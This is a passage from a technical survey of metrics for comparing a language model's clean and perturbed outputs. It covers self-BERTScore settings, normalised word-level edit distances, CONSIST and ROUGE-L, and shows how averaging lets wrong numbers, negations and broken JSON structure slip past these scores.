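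Software such as modern_bert_score, a newer package for computing BERTScore, calculates the weights from the references alone and applies them to both texts. If the clean outputs are the references, a word that appears only in the perturbed outputs gets the highest possible weight, which affects precision. If the perturbed outputs are the references, words found only in the clean outputs get that weight. Swapping the two sets therefore changes the weighted F1.

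Idf weighting also makes models harder to compare when their outputs are scored by self-comparison. With human-written references, the weights are the same for every model, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but in self-comparison they are computed from each model's own outputs. If one model begins every summary with "This study found", those words get almost no weight in its scores, though they may get much more in another model's. Computing the weights from a fixed set of texts, such as the clean input articles, would avoid this problem.

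Idf weights are also a problem in small experiments because, according to PyPI, they become inaccurate when there are few references. With a single pair, every reference token has a weight of ln(2/2) = 0, so the weighted average is zero divided by zero. The modern_bert_score code then returns an F1 of zero, even if the two outputs are identical.

### Settings that change the number

Two people can compute the BERTScore of the same two texts and get different results. The table lists the main reasons, along with the default settings for English in the developers' library.

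| Setting | Default | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI, ModernBERT |
| Layer | 17 of 24 | Depends on the encoder |
| Idf weighting | Off | On, with weights from the references |
| Baseline rescaling | Off | On |
| Maximum length | 510 tokens | 8,192 tokens with ModernBERT |

The library supports about 130 encoders. Its documentation recommends DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI, because that encoder's scores agree best with human ratings, but the default is still RoBERTa-large. DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI has had extra training on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, which seems suitable preparation for comparing meanings. Zhang and colleagues found that such training helped a version of BERT slightly, raising the correlation with human ratings on German-to-English translations from 0.68 to 0.70.

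An encoder processes a text in a series of layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token, and the user has to pick which layer's vectors to compare. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings of translations from a 2016 competition. This was layer 17 for RoBERTa-large and a middle layer for most encoders. Agreement dropped noticeably in the final layers, where the vectors are probably more specialised for guessing hidden words. Since they chose the layers using translations, other layers might work better for comparing a model's summaries with each other.

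To make results traceable, the library prints a code with every score, such as `roberta-large_L17_no-idf_version=0.3.0(hug_trans=2.3.0)`. This gives the encoder, the layer, the idf setting, and the versions of the library and of Transformers, the software that runs the encoder. The versions are included because updates can change the scores. The code ends in "rescaled" if the user switched rescaling on. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and tools for using them, includes the same kind of code in its own version of BERTScore. Repeated spaces in the text can also affect the score because RoBERTa turns them into extra tokens, so the library's PyPI page recommends removing them first.

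Truncation is the setting most likely to cause serious errors. RoBERTa-large accepts up to 512 tokens, including two special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the text. The remaining 510 hold roughly 400 English words, and the library discards everything after that. *BERT Score* in TorchMetrics, another widely used package, also has a default limit of 512 tokens.

If a model writes two 1,000-word reports that are identical for the first 500 words and then reach opposite conclusions, truncation makes their SB exactly 1. Truncation can also make the score too low. If the perturbed output begins with a long introduction that the clean output lacks, the introduction pushes later material past the limit. The clean output still contains this material, but it now has no match, so recall falls as if the model had left it out. One-sentence summaries fit within the limit, but long answers may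 not.

Newer encoders make the problem much rarer. ModernBERT, introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner and colleagues, 2025), accepts up to 8,192 tokens. The developers' library was last updated before ModernBERT came out (*bert-score 0.3.13*; Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2023) and had no newer release by July 2026, so researchers who use ModernBERT have to choose a layer themselves. According to its PyPI entry, *modern_bert_score* uses layer 12 for ModernBERT-base and keeps the original layer 17 for RoBERTa-large. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, also uses ModernBERT-base but takes the vectors from layer 22, the last layer, so its BERTScores aren't comparable with those from *modern_bert_score* even though the encoder is the same.

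*HOLogicBench* splits texts that exceed even this limit into windows of 8,192 tokens, with neighbouring windows overlapping by 1,024 tokens. Tokens in the first half of an overlap take their vectors from the earlier window, and those in the second half take theirs from the later one, so each token has reasonable context on both sides. The matching then runs over the two complete texts, so a token near the start of one can match a token near the end of the other.

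Longer texts probably also get higher scores, because each token is scored by its best match and a longer text contains more candidates. If so, a baseline computed from single sentences is too low for long outputs, and an average over short and long outputs combines scores that aren't comparable.

### The original tests

BERTScore's reputation rests largely on the tests in its original paper. The most extensive tests used human-rated translations from 149 systems in WMT18, a 2018 translation competition. For single sentences translated from German to English, BERTScore's F1 had a Kendall correlation of 0.550 with the human ratings, compared with 0.415 for a sentence-level version of BLEU. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs of translations that a metric and the human ratings rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, BERTScore's ranking matched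 the human one for about 78 percent of pairs, and BLEU's for about 71 percent.

BERTScore had much less room to improve on BLEU when Zhang and colleagues compared whole translation systems, averaging scores over many sentences. For German to English, the Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.999 for BERTScore and 0.971 for BLEU. BERTScore's advantage on single sentences is more relevant here because SB compares two individual outputs.

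F1 did less well in a test on image captions. Zhang and colleagues used captions from twelve systems entered in a 2015 competition based on the COCO set of photographs. They compared each system's average score with the share of its captions that people judged at least as good as a human caption. The correlation was 0.888 for recall but only 0.322 for F1, because precision had a slightly negative correlation of −0.105. These figures are imprecise with only twelve systems, but the gap is large enough that F1 can't be assumed to work equally well for every kind of text, even though Zhang and colleagues reasonably recommend it for translation.

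Two other tests come closer to self-comparison, because neither text in a pair was a correct answer for the other. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of questions from Quora and checked whether BERTScore was higher for duplicates than for other pairs. They also used PAWS, a set of deliberately difficult pairs made by swapping words. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but mean different things.

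They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than one with different meanings. Guessing gives 0.5. On the ordinary questions, F1 reached an AUC of 0.761, only a little better than ROUGE-L's 0.740. On PAWS, F1 reached 0.685, while ROUGE-L fell to 0.536, close to guessing.

The PAWS result supports the claim that contextual embeddings capture more than shared words, but it isn't strong in absolute terms. In almost a third of such comparisons, the pair with different meanings scored higher. Embeddings also weren't far ahead of the best older method, CharacTER, a score based on character edits, which reached 0.650. BERT reached 0.831 when other researchers trained it specifically on examples of this kind.

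All the tests on translations and captions compared system outputs with human-written texts, so none of them shows that BERTScore is a good measure of how much a model's output changes under perturbation. Many translations from 2018 had clumsy grammar or mistranslated words, and a score could do well by separating these from fluent translations. Two outputs from a current model are usually both fluent and similar in style, so the differences to detect are smaller. The question pairs avoid this problem to some extent, but they are short, and the PAWS pairs differ in a way that outputs rarely do.

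Researchers nevertheless use BERTScore to compare two versions of a text without a reference. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had GPT-4o summarise articles and then edit the summaries, if necessary, for audiences such as children or managers. They used BERTScore F1 with RoBERTa-large to measure how well the information in the original and edited summaries matched, and Levenshtein distance to measure how many tokens had changed.

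The two scores had a correlation of −0.99 over 720 pairs of summaries, and −0.92 when people did the editing. Some of this agreement came from summaries that the editor left unchanged, which have a BERTScore of 1 and an edit distance of 0. Rewriting a summary for children may also remove information as well as change the wording, which should affect both scores. Still, if BERTScore mainly measured meaning, it should diverge from the edit count whenever an editor only rephrased something. With a correlation of −0.99, there was very little divergence, and counting edits would have given almost the same results in this experiment.

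## The view that the output should read the same: normalised word-level edit distance

Even where an edit count and BERTScore agree, the edit count can be preferable because some uses depend on the exact wording. A hospital program might search each summary for the words "cut deaths by" and copy the number that follows into a spreadsheet. It would find 30 in the clean output but nothing in output A, which has "reduced mortality by" instead. Bremerman, Ren and May (2022), in *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*, raise the same concern about translation models that pass their output to other software, where a tiny difference in wording can cause a large error later.

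Stable wording also helps people who review text. If a doctor has approved the clean output for a leaflet, someone has to check any new version before it goes out, even if it turns out to mean the same. There is more to check when more words have changed. Software regression tests make the same kind of comparison between the outputs of a new version of a system and stored outputs from the old one, although there the system changes rather than the input.

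The edit rate suits these uses. It is the number of word edits that separate the clean and perturbed outputs, divided by a length. An edit rate of 0.1 means roughly one changed word in ten, and software can list the changes. For output B the list has a single entry, "80" in place of "30", so a reviewer would find the error immediately even though the score is low (and would be lower in a longer output). The edit rate also needs no encoder, so two people who split the texts into words in the same way and use the same divisor will get the same number.

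### Counting the edits

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. The sequences can be made of letters, words or tokens. Li and colleagues use words.

Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the clean output and the first j words of the perturbed output. Turning i words into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and likewise D(0, j) = j. The other values follow from

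$$D(i,j) = \begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j-1) & \text{if words } i \text{ and } j \text{ match} \\ 1 + \min\{D(i-1,\,j),\ D(i,\,j-1),\ D(i-1,\,j-1)\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The three options in the minimum correspond to deleting word i, inserting word j, and replacing word i with word j. This table applies the rule to "the drug cut deaths" and "the new drug reduced deaths".

| | (nothing) | the | new | drug | reduced | deaths |
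|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **the** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **drug** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **cut** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **deaths** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The last cell gives a distance of 2, and we can find the edits by working back from it. The final words are both "deaths", so the 2 comes from the cell for "cut" and "reduced", where a substitution added one edit. The other edit is the insertion of "new".

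The number of cells is roughly the product of the two lengths, or about a million for two 1,000-word outputs. Each cell takes a comparison and at most a choice between three numbers, so an ordinary laptop can score a large test set without a graphics processor.

In the running example, the shortest sequence of edits from the clean output to output A inserts "among older patients" at the beginning, substitutes "medicine", "reduced" and "mortality", and deletes "in older patients" from the end. This takes nine edits, only one fewer than replacing every word. Output B takes one edit. The clean output has ten words, so the edit rates are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

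### What to divide by

A raw count of edits is hard to interpret unless you know how long the strings are. In *A Contextual Normalised Edit Distance*, de la Higuera and Micó (2008) point out that "as" is two letter edits away from "on", and "performer" is also two away from the misspelling "peforme". The counts are equal although the first pair has no letters in common and the second is nearly identical.

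Dividing by the length of the clean output follows the word error rate, the standard score in speech recognition, which divides the number of edits between a system's transcript and the correct transcript by the length of the correct one. This form of the edit rate has no upper limit. If the clean output is "deaths fell" and the perturbed output is ten words long and contains neither word, the edit rate is 10/2, or 5.

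Dividing by the length of the longer output keeps the rate between 0 and 1, because one can always substitute words one for one and then insert or delete the rest. The rate is also the same whichever output is treated as the original. Li and colleagues don't name their divisor, but it can't be the longer length, because at least one of their edit rates is above 1.

Dividing the number of edits by the longer text's length can violate the triangle inequality. A distance should satisfy this inequality, which means that going from one text to another through a third can't be shorter than going directly. Suppose the texts are ab, aba and ba, where each letter stands for a word. Going from ab to ba takes two edits and the longer length is 2, so the distance is 1. Going from ab to aba takes one insertion and the longer length is 3, so the distance is 1/3. Going from aba to ba takes one deletion,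 so the distance is also 1/3. The route through aba therefore totals 2/3, which is less than the direct distance of 1.

Yujian and Bo (2007), in *A Normalized Levenshtein Distance Metric*, give a formula that avoids this flaw. For two texts of n and m words that are d edits apart, it is

$$\frac{2d}{n + m + d}$$

The direct distance from ab to ba is now 4/6, or 2/3, and each half of the detour is 2/6, or 1/3, so the detour also totals 2/3. When all edits have equal weight, the formula satisfies the triangle inequality for any three texts.

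An older proposal divides the total weight of the edits by the number of steps in the edit path, counting a matched word as a step with zero weight. Marzal and Vidal (1993), in *Computation of normalized edit distance and applications*, define their distance as the lowest such ratio that any path achieves. The path with the lowest ratio isn't always the one with the fewest edits. If each edit has a weight of 1, turning "Deaths fell sharply" into "sharply reduced mortality" with three substitutions gives a ratio of 3/3. Keeping "sharply", deleting the two words before it and inserting two after it takes four edits in five steps, a ratio of 4/5. One therefore can't get this distance by computing the ordinary one and then normalising it. Their algorithm is also slower, taking on the order of a billion operations for two 1,000-word outputs.

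Yujian and Bo believed that no earlier normalised edit distance satisfied the triangle inequality. A later proof showed that Marzal and Vidal's earlier distance satisfies it when all edits have the same weight.

The next table shows how the choice of divisor affects four comparisons with the clean output. In the third, the other text has ten words, none of which appear in the clean output. In the fourth, the other text repeats the clean output and adds five words.

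| Method | Output A | Output B | No shared words | Five words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by clean length | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Divide by longer length | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Lowest ratio of cost to steps | 0.69 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2d/(n + m + d) | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Yujian and Bo's formula reaches 1 only when one of the texts is empty. Two outputs of equal length can't score above 0.67 even if they share no words, so readers might mistake that score for partial agreement.

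The triangle inequality matters when one adds up distances. If a team runs a regression test on every release and the outputs change by at most 0.05 each time, the inequality guarantees that they change by at most 0.5 over ten releases. Some fast search algorithms also rely on it. A perturbation test that only compares each perturbed output with its clean output doesn't need it.

A divisor that breaks the rule can still work well in practice. De la Higuera and Micó classified handwritten digits by comparing strings that traced their outlines. Dividing by the longer length gave the lowest error rate, 4.85 percent, followed by Marzal and Vidal's distance with 5.04 percent and Yujian and Bo's with 5.19 percent. Without normalisation the error rate was 6.19 percent, so normalising at all mattered more than the choice of method. Digit outlines differ greatly from summaries, so the small differences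 between the normalised versions are a poor guide to choosing one for text.

As with the PDR, one can average the rates over a test set or pool them by adding up the edits and word counts before dividing. If a ten-word output has nine edits and a 90-word output has none, the average is 0.45 and the pooled rate is 0.09. The average weights every output equally, while the pooled rate is closer to the share of the text that a reviewer would have to reread.

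### Moved, added and replaced words

Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving a phrase. "In older patients the drug cut deaths by 30 percent" contains the same ten words as the clean output, but the shortest sequence of edits deletes "in older patients" from the end and inserts it at the beginning. What a reader would see as one change therefore counts as six word edits, for an edit rate of 0.6.

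Translation edit rate (TER), which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) examined in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, adds such an operation and counts the move of a whole phrase as one edit, so this example would score 0.1. TER normally compares a translation with a reference, but it can also compare two outputs. Whether a move should count as one edit depends on the purpose. A reviewer would probably accept that count, but a program that expects the result at the start of the sentence might fail if the phrase moved.

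A difference in length sets a minimum edit rate, because each extra word must be inserted or deleted. A perturbed output that repeats the clean output and adds 50% more words scores 0.5 when the number of edits is divided by the clean length, even if every added word is true and useful. If the clean output is the longer text and the perturbed output omits the extra part, the rate is 0.33, because the same number of edits is divided by a greater length.

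This can be a nuisance with chat models, which sometimes begin with a phrase like "Here is a summary of the article:". Those seven words add 0.7 to the edit rate of a ten-word summary. One could strip such openings before scoring, but not when testing whether a program can read the output, since the opening might be what makes the program fail.

Completely reworded outputs get similar scores, near the top of the scale. The ten-word sentence "the local team won its third match in a row" happens to have "the" and "in" in the same positions as the clean output, so its edit rate is 0.8, lower than that of the harmless paraphrase, output A. When few words remain in place, the score depends largely on accidental matches between common words.

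Li and colleagues' edit rates also cluster near the top of the scale when the input is paraphrased. They trained BART in three different ways to summarise CNN/DailyMail news articles. The three models' edit rates ranged from 0.14 to 0.75 when the articles contained typos and deletions, but from 0.86 to 0.89 when the articles were paraphrased. The models may really have been about equally unstable under paraphrase, but edit rates this high leave little room to show a difference.

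Small decisions about what counts as a word also change the result. The output "The drug cut deaths by 30% in older patients." is almost the same as the clean output, but software that splits text at spaces counts four edits. "The" doesn't match "the", "30%" doesn't match "30", "percent" is missing, and the full stop makes "patients." a different word from "patients". The edit rate is 0.4, four times that of output B. Lowercasing both outputs and removing punctuation reduces it to 0.1.

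Removing punctuation isn't always safe, though. It turns "1.5" into "15", and it can hide a missing bracket that stops code from running. Splitting at spaces also fails for languages such as Japanese that don't normally put spaces between words, because a whole sentence would count as one word and its edit rate could only be 0 or 1.

### Edits as a measure of effort

Snover and colleagues describe TER as the amount of editing a person would have to do to make a translation match a reference exactly. In their writing-style study, Gröner and Chiou similarly use edit distance as a proxy for the effort of adapting a summary to its audience. Gröner and Chiou count tokens, so replacing a rare word that is split into four tokens can count as four edits, though a person would think of it as one replacement.

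Their experiment with 30 people illustrates how the number of edits can be a poor measure of effort. One system kept a list of each participant's apparent preferences and used it to write the next summary. The people who edited its summaries all seemed to delete whole sentences and rephrase very little. Deleting a 20-token sentence counts as 20 edits but takes a few seconds, while correcting a single figure counts as about one edit and might require going back to the article.

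Before editing, the participants also rated how appropriate each summary was for its audience, from 0 to 100. The correlation between these ratings and the edit distance was −0.32. Participants tended to make more changes to summaries they had rated lower, but the edit distance was only a rough guide to the rating. Gröner and Chiou didn't measure effort separately for each summary, so their results can't show how well edit distance reflects it.

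The edit rate in a perturbation test is better understood as the amount of text that changed, because nobody edits the perturbed output back into the clean one. That amount is still useful for planning a review.

### Other ways to compare wording

The strictest test of stable wording is whether the outputs are identical. Bremerman and colleagues applied this test to translation, using what they call natural asemantic variation, which means changes to a sentence that should leave its translation the same. For example, a Japanese speaker can say "she returned the book to me" with a more or less formal verb, or with a word for "me" that men typically use, and these differences don't show up in ordinary English.

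To test it, they used data from the language-learning company Duolingo, which had collected an average of about 300 accepted translations of each English sentence. They gave these variants to translation models and looked at how often the English outputs were identical. Their score, CONSIST, groups identical outputs, ranks the groups by size, and divides the size of each group by its rank. If 1,000 variants produce one translation 750 times, another 200 times and a third 50 times, the score is

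$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{750}{1} + \frac{200}{2} + \frac{50}{3}\right) \approx 0.87$$

A model scores 1 on CONSIST if it always gives the same translation. The lowest possible score, when every translation is different, depends on the number of variants. It is below 0.01 for 1,000 variants, 0.29 for ten, and (1/1 + 1/2)/2, or 0.75, for just a clean and a perturbed input. CONSIST values are therefore hard to compare between tests with different numbers of variants, and for a single pair it is simpler to report whether the outputs matched.

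CONSIST counts identical outputs, so it doesn't measure how much the other outputs differ. The translation model M2M-100 translated the Portuguese "por favor, não a desperte agora" as "Please don't wake her up now". When "por favor" was replaced with "por obséquio", a less common way of saying please, the model produced "For obsession, don't wake her up now". CONSIST would have fallen by the same amount if the second translation had been "Please do not wake her up now".

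Like the flip rate, CONSIST becomes too strict as outputs get longer. If each word has an independent 1 percent chance of changing, a ten-word output stays identical about 90 percent of the time, but a 200-word output only 13 percent of the time. An edit rate would be about 0.01 in both cases. Bremerman and colleagues acknowledge that CONSIST may not work well on long outputs, and as an alternative they average BLEU over all pairs of translations of the same sentence. Both scores rank the four models they compared in the same order for Portuguese, so the exact count seems to lose little information when sentences are short.

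Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, altered a model's stored data instead of its input, but they also had to compare two outputs. One of their measures is the number of token positions at which the outputs differ, divided by the length of the longer output. This is simpler than Levenshtein distance, but it doesn't account for insertions. Adding "yes" to the beginning of the clean output shifts every word by one position, so none of the 11 positions match and the measure reaches its maximum of 1, while the edit rate is 0.1.

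Yamamoto and Matsuura measure similarity in wording with ROUGE-L between the two outputs, after reducing words to their stems so that "patient" matches "patients". In the running example, ROUGE-L between the clean and perturbed outputs is 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B. They chose it over BLEU partly because they think BLEU penalises legitimate reordering too heavily in long outputs. But ROUGE-L can penalise reordering more heavily than BLEU does. Moving "in older patients" to the front of the clean output lowers ROUGE-L from 1 to 0.70, but BLEU only to 0.79.

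ROUGE-L is also closely related to the edit rate. The textbook chapter *Serial Computations of Levenshtein Distances* treats finding the longest common subsequence as equivalent to a simple form of Levenshtein distance. If substitutions aren't allowed, one has to delete every word of the clean output outside the common subsequence and insert every such word of the perturbed output. With texts of n and m words and a common subsequence of length L, this takes n + m − 2L edits, and

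$$1 - F_1 = 1 - \frac{2L}{n + m} = \frac{n + m - 2L}{n + m}$$

For output A, that is 12/20, or 0.6. So one minus the ROUGE-L between two outputs is an edit rate that counts replacing a word as two edits and divides by the outputs' combined length. Reporting it next to the ordinary edit rate adds very little information.

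## Which harmful changes the similarity scores miss

Two outputs can have a high similarity score even when one is badly wrong. Output B, for example, contains a wrong figure but has an edit rate of only 0.1. Self-BERTScore has the same weakness, because both scores average over the whole text and, by default, weight every word or token equally.

### How length dilutes an error

Suppose the clean and perturbed outputs have n tokens each and differ in only one. If the change doesn't affect the vectors of the neighbouring tokens, the other n − 1 tokens each have a best match with a cosine of 1. Let c be the cosine of the changed token's best match. Precision, recall and F1 are then all equal:

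$$F_1 = \frac{(n - 1) + c}{n} = 1 - \frac{1 - c}{n}$$

So 1 − SB is (1 − c)/n. If every token is a whole word, the edit rate is 1/n.

Two figures like 30 and 80 have similar uses, so a c of 0.9 is plausible for them. One such wrong figure in a 100-token summary gives a 1 − SB of 0.001 and an edit rate of 0.01. A harmless paraphrase of the whole summary, with an average best match of 0.93, gives a 1 − SB of 0.07, seventy times as high. The table compares these with some other changes, using invented cosines and a baseline of 0.83 for rescaling.

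| Change to a 100-token output | 1 − SB | 1 − SB, rescaled | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong figure (c = 0.9) | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| One wrong figure (c = 0) | 0.010 | 0.059 | 0.01 |
| "Not" added (best match 0.8) | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Last 20 tokens missing (best matches 0.85) | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.20 |
| Harmless paraphrase (average match 0.93) | 0.070 | 0.412 | 0.90, if reworded as heavily as output A |

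Rescaling multiplies every value of 1 − SB by the same factor, so the value for the paraphrase is still seventy times the value for the wrong figure. Any threshold strict enough to flag the wrong figure would also flag the paraphrase.

Adding a word lowers F1 by only about half as much as it lowers precision, even if the word reverses the meaning. If "the result was significant" becomes "the result was not significant", every token of the clean output still has a match, so recall stays at 1 and only precision falls.

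In the row where c is 0, the encoder treats 30 and 80 as completely unrelated. Even then, the wrong figure counts as only a seventh as much change as the paraphrase. The averaging is therefore a problem for any encoder, unless it also changes the vectors of the surrounding words when a figure changes or a "not" appears.

Real encoders do this to some extent. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a BERTScore of 0.97 between "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with "20%". For a sentence of about eight tokens, the formula with a c of 0.9 gives a 1 − SB of 0.0125, less than half the reported 0.03. Either the similarity between the two figures is below 0.9, or the embeddings of neighbouring tokens changed too. Even so, 0.03 is a small drop for a tenfold error in such a short text.

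Idf weighting helps a little. If hardly any other summary contains the changed figure, its weight might be 6.5 while the other tokens average 2. The figure then makes up about 3 percent of the total weight instead of 1 percent, and 1 − SB rises from 0.001 to 0.003.

A reference-based score can also drop only slightly when a harmful change affects few words. If a 100-word summary has a ROUGE-L of 0.40 against a 100-word reference, one wrong figure can lower the score by at most 0.01, to 0.39, which is a PDR of 0.025. If the reference doesn't mention the figure, the score doesn't drop.

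### Tests with known errors

Several researchers have tested BERTScore on texts with known errors. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) used German sentences that each had two correct English translations and at least one wrong one. For example, "Ich habe mich konzentriert" can become "I focused" or "I've been concentrating", but not "I've focused me". BERTScore passed if it rated the two correct translations as more similar to each other than to a wrong one. Dilution should make this comparison difficult, because a correct translation often shares more words with the wrong one than with the other correct one.

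BERTScore passed in 75.5 percent of cases, and BLEU in only 36.2 percent. BERTScore passed every case where the error was an obviously wrong translation of an ambiguous German word. It passed 42.9 percent of cases with errors in function words, such as prepositions, and 40 percent of those with punctuation errors. Some of these categories may have had as few as five examples, so the exact percentages mean little. The pattern still fits Hanna and Bojar's conclusion that BERTScore is less sensitive to small errors, especially when the two texts are similar in wording or style, as two outputs from the same model usually are.

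Hanna and Bojar cite earlier findings that BERT can be insensitive to negation, represents numbers imprecisely and has limited knowledge of antonyms. Antonyms are difficult for any encoder that learns by filling in hidden words, because "deaths rose" and "deaths fell" appear in much the same contexts. However, the earlier studies didn't test BERTScore, and Hanna and Bojar warn that it is hard to predict how these weaknesses affect the score.

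He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, planted errors in text to control their number. For summaries, they used 100 news articles that each had an original summary and ten more written by other people. They scored the original summary against the other ten, then damaged it more and more, scoring it again each time. A metric passed if its average score kept falling as the damage increased. They designed 18 kinds of damage, including removing prepositions, negating sentences and swapping names between sentences. They measured the amount of damage by edit rate, which they halved for swaps because Levenshtein distance has no swap operation.

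BERTScore passed most of the tests, including negation and swapped names. Its main failure was on truncation, where He and colleagues cut off the end of the summary. Recall fell as it should, but precision rose enough to keep F1 from falling. They suggest that different summaries of the same article tend to agree more at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end removes the words with the worst matches. Recall wrongly rose from 0.266 to 0.332 when they replaced the summary with a copy of the entire article, though F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.065.

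These results don't apply directly to self-comparison. A text compared with itself has a BERTScore of 1, so damage can only lower the score, and the metric would pass the tests almost automatically. For this reason, He and colleagues avoided such a set-up for MAUVE, another metric they tested. Truncation would therefore lower SB, but perhaps not by much. In the table above, removing a fifth of the summary raises 1 − SB only about a fifth as much as the harmless paraphrase does. Likewise, passing the negation test shows that negating sentences lowers the average score, but not that negation lowers it more than rewording does.

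They also ran an automatic search for errors that BERTScore tolerates. Starting from a correct translation, a program tried deleting each token or replacing it with one of 16 candidates, kept the edit that left BERTScore highest, and repeated this until it had changed enough of the text. Some of the resulting errors even raised the score. Changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised it by 0.28 percent, and changing "a" to "an" before "44 year old" raised it by 0.37 percent. (These must be scores against a separate reference translation, because nothing can be more similar to a text than the text itself.)

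Such cases show that a score can fail to penalize a wrong number, but they come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often this happens. When He and colleagues turned the patterns into general rules, such as swapping pronouns, and applied them to the whole set of translations, BERTScore didn't generally miss the resulting errors.

*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) tested whether BERTScore could separate valid generated texts from texts with added noise. Depending on the underlying model, it could perform as poorly as random guessing. Targeted noise was harder to detect than noise spread evenly over the text. The paper takes this as a sign that the scores depend more on which tokens are present than on whether their order makes sense.

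### Wrong numbers

*FinNuE* is a much larger test of numbers alone. Huang and colleagues took sentences from company filings, financial news and social media, and changed only one number in each. In one example, "Revenue increased by 4%" had a BERTScore of 0.9764 with "Revenue increased by 40%" but only 0.9639 with "Revenue increased by 3.56%", although 3.56 is far closer to 4. The encoder splits "3.56" into three tokens, two of which have no good match in the other sentence, whereas "4" and "40" are single tokens with similar vectors.

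However, BERTScore partly reflects the size of a change. Huang and colleagues made up to nine altered versions of each sentence and checked whether the one with the closest number scored higher than the one with the most distant number. With a standard version of BERT, it did for 92 percent of sentences when they changed the numbers at random, and for 83 percent when they used rules such as adding a decimal place or a zero. Results were about as good with FinBERT, which was further trained on financial documents.

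Accuracy was much lower when Huang and colleagues compared pairs built from different sentences. The pair with the smaller numerical change scored higher in 67 percent of cases for random changes and 48 percent for rule-based ones, which is about chance. They call this near-complete failure, but dilution could explain much of it. A wrong number in a 40-token sentence lowers the score by about a quarter as much as the same error in a ten-token sentence, so sentence length may affect the scores more than the size of the numerical change.

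The size of an error often matters little in a perturbation test. A summary that gives the fall in deaths as 31 percent instead of 30 is wrong, though 80 would be worse. It matters more whether a wrong number scores lower than a harmless rewording, and *FinNuE* doesn't test this because every pair differs only in its number. It also uses encoders from 2018 and 2019, as do the tests by Hanna and Bojar and by He and colleagues. Newer encoders may represent numbers and negation better, but BERTScore would still average similarity over all the tokens.

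### Structured output

Programs often use a language model to produce JSON, a text format in which each value has a field name and fields can contain other fields. A small change in its structure can matter a great deal. For example, `{"user": {"name": "John", "age": 30}}` and `{"user_name": "John", "user_age": 30}` contain the same information, but a program that looks up "name" inside "user" will find nothing in the second version.

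Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, developed semantic tree edit distance (STED), a similarity measure for structured outputs. According to their introduction, BERTScore stayed above 0.95 whether they broke the structure or only reordered the fields, while STED was 0.23 for the broken structure and above 0.95 for the reordering.

They were testing their own measure, and their detailed results support only part of this claim. BERTScore was 0.989 when they moved separate fields into a group, but 0.897 when they flattened groups as in the example above. STED gave 0 and 0.051 for these two changes, neither of which matches the 0.23 in the introduction. They also sorted the fields by name before computing BERTScore, which undoes any reordering, so the experiment didn't measure how BERTScore responds to reordered fields.

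Their results for content are more informative. They made 750 versions of JSON outputs with changed content and 750 that reworded the same content. BERTScore averaged 0.958 for changed content and 0.960 for rewording, so it hardly distinguished the two. STED did better, averaging 0.954 and 0.981, but the gap of 0.027 is smaller than the standard deviation of its scores for changed content (0.039). A threshold between the averages would misclassify many individual outputs.

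STED turns each output into a tree, with a node for every field and value. At each level, it pairs the nodes of the two trees to make their total difference as small as possible, regardless of field order. It compares names and other text using embeddings, but requires numbers to match exactly. It then divides the difference at each level by the number of nodes there, so a single error is again diluted by the correct fields around it. If an object has 40 fields and one contains the wrong number, similarity falls by at most about 1/40, or 0.025.

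Whether a change is harmless also depends on who or what reads the output. STED treats the field names "user_name" and "userName" as equivalent, and it still gave an average score of 0.856 after Wang and colleagues renamed every field. A person would probably agree that little had changed, but a program that looks up "user_name" would fail. Wang and colleagues also tested a plain tree edit distance that compared only structure, so it gave a perfect score of 1 to every output with changed content.

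Tree methods can also compare computer code, since software can parse a program into a tree. They take more computation than a word count, because STED's matching step takes time proportional to the cube of the number of branches at a node. They also work only on output that parses. If a perturbation makes the model produce invalid JSON, there is no tree to compare, so it makes sense to report this separately as a failure.

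### Finding the part that changed most

One can divide both outputs into segments and look for the segment that changed most, instead of averaging over the whole text. Li and colleagues built their training method, S²R², around this idea. It splits the text at punctuation marks and represents each segment by the average of its token vectors. The cost for each pair of clean and perturbed segments is one minus the cosine between their vectors. The following costs are invented, with clean segments in the rows and perturbed segments in the columns.

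| | "side effects doubled" | "the drug cut deaths by 80 percent" |
|---|---|---|
| **"the drug cut deaths by 30 percent"** | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| **"side effects doubled"** | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The next step finds the transport plan with the lowest total cost. A plan specifies how much of each clean segment to match with each perturbed one. Here, the plan matches the two statements about deaths with each other, and likewise the two about side effects, even though they have switched places. A plan can also divide a segment's weight among several others, which helps when the model has split one sentence into two.

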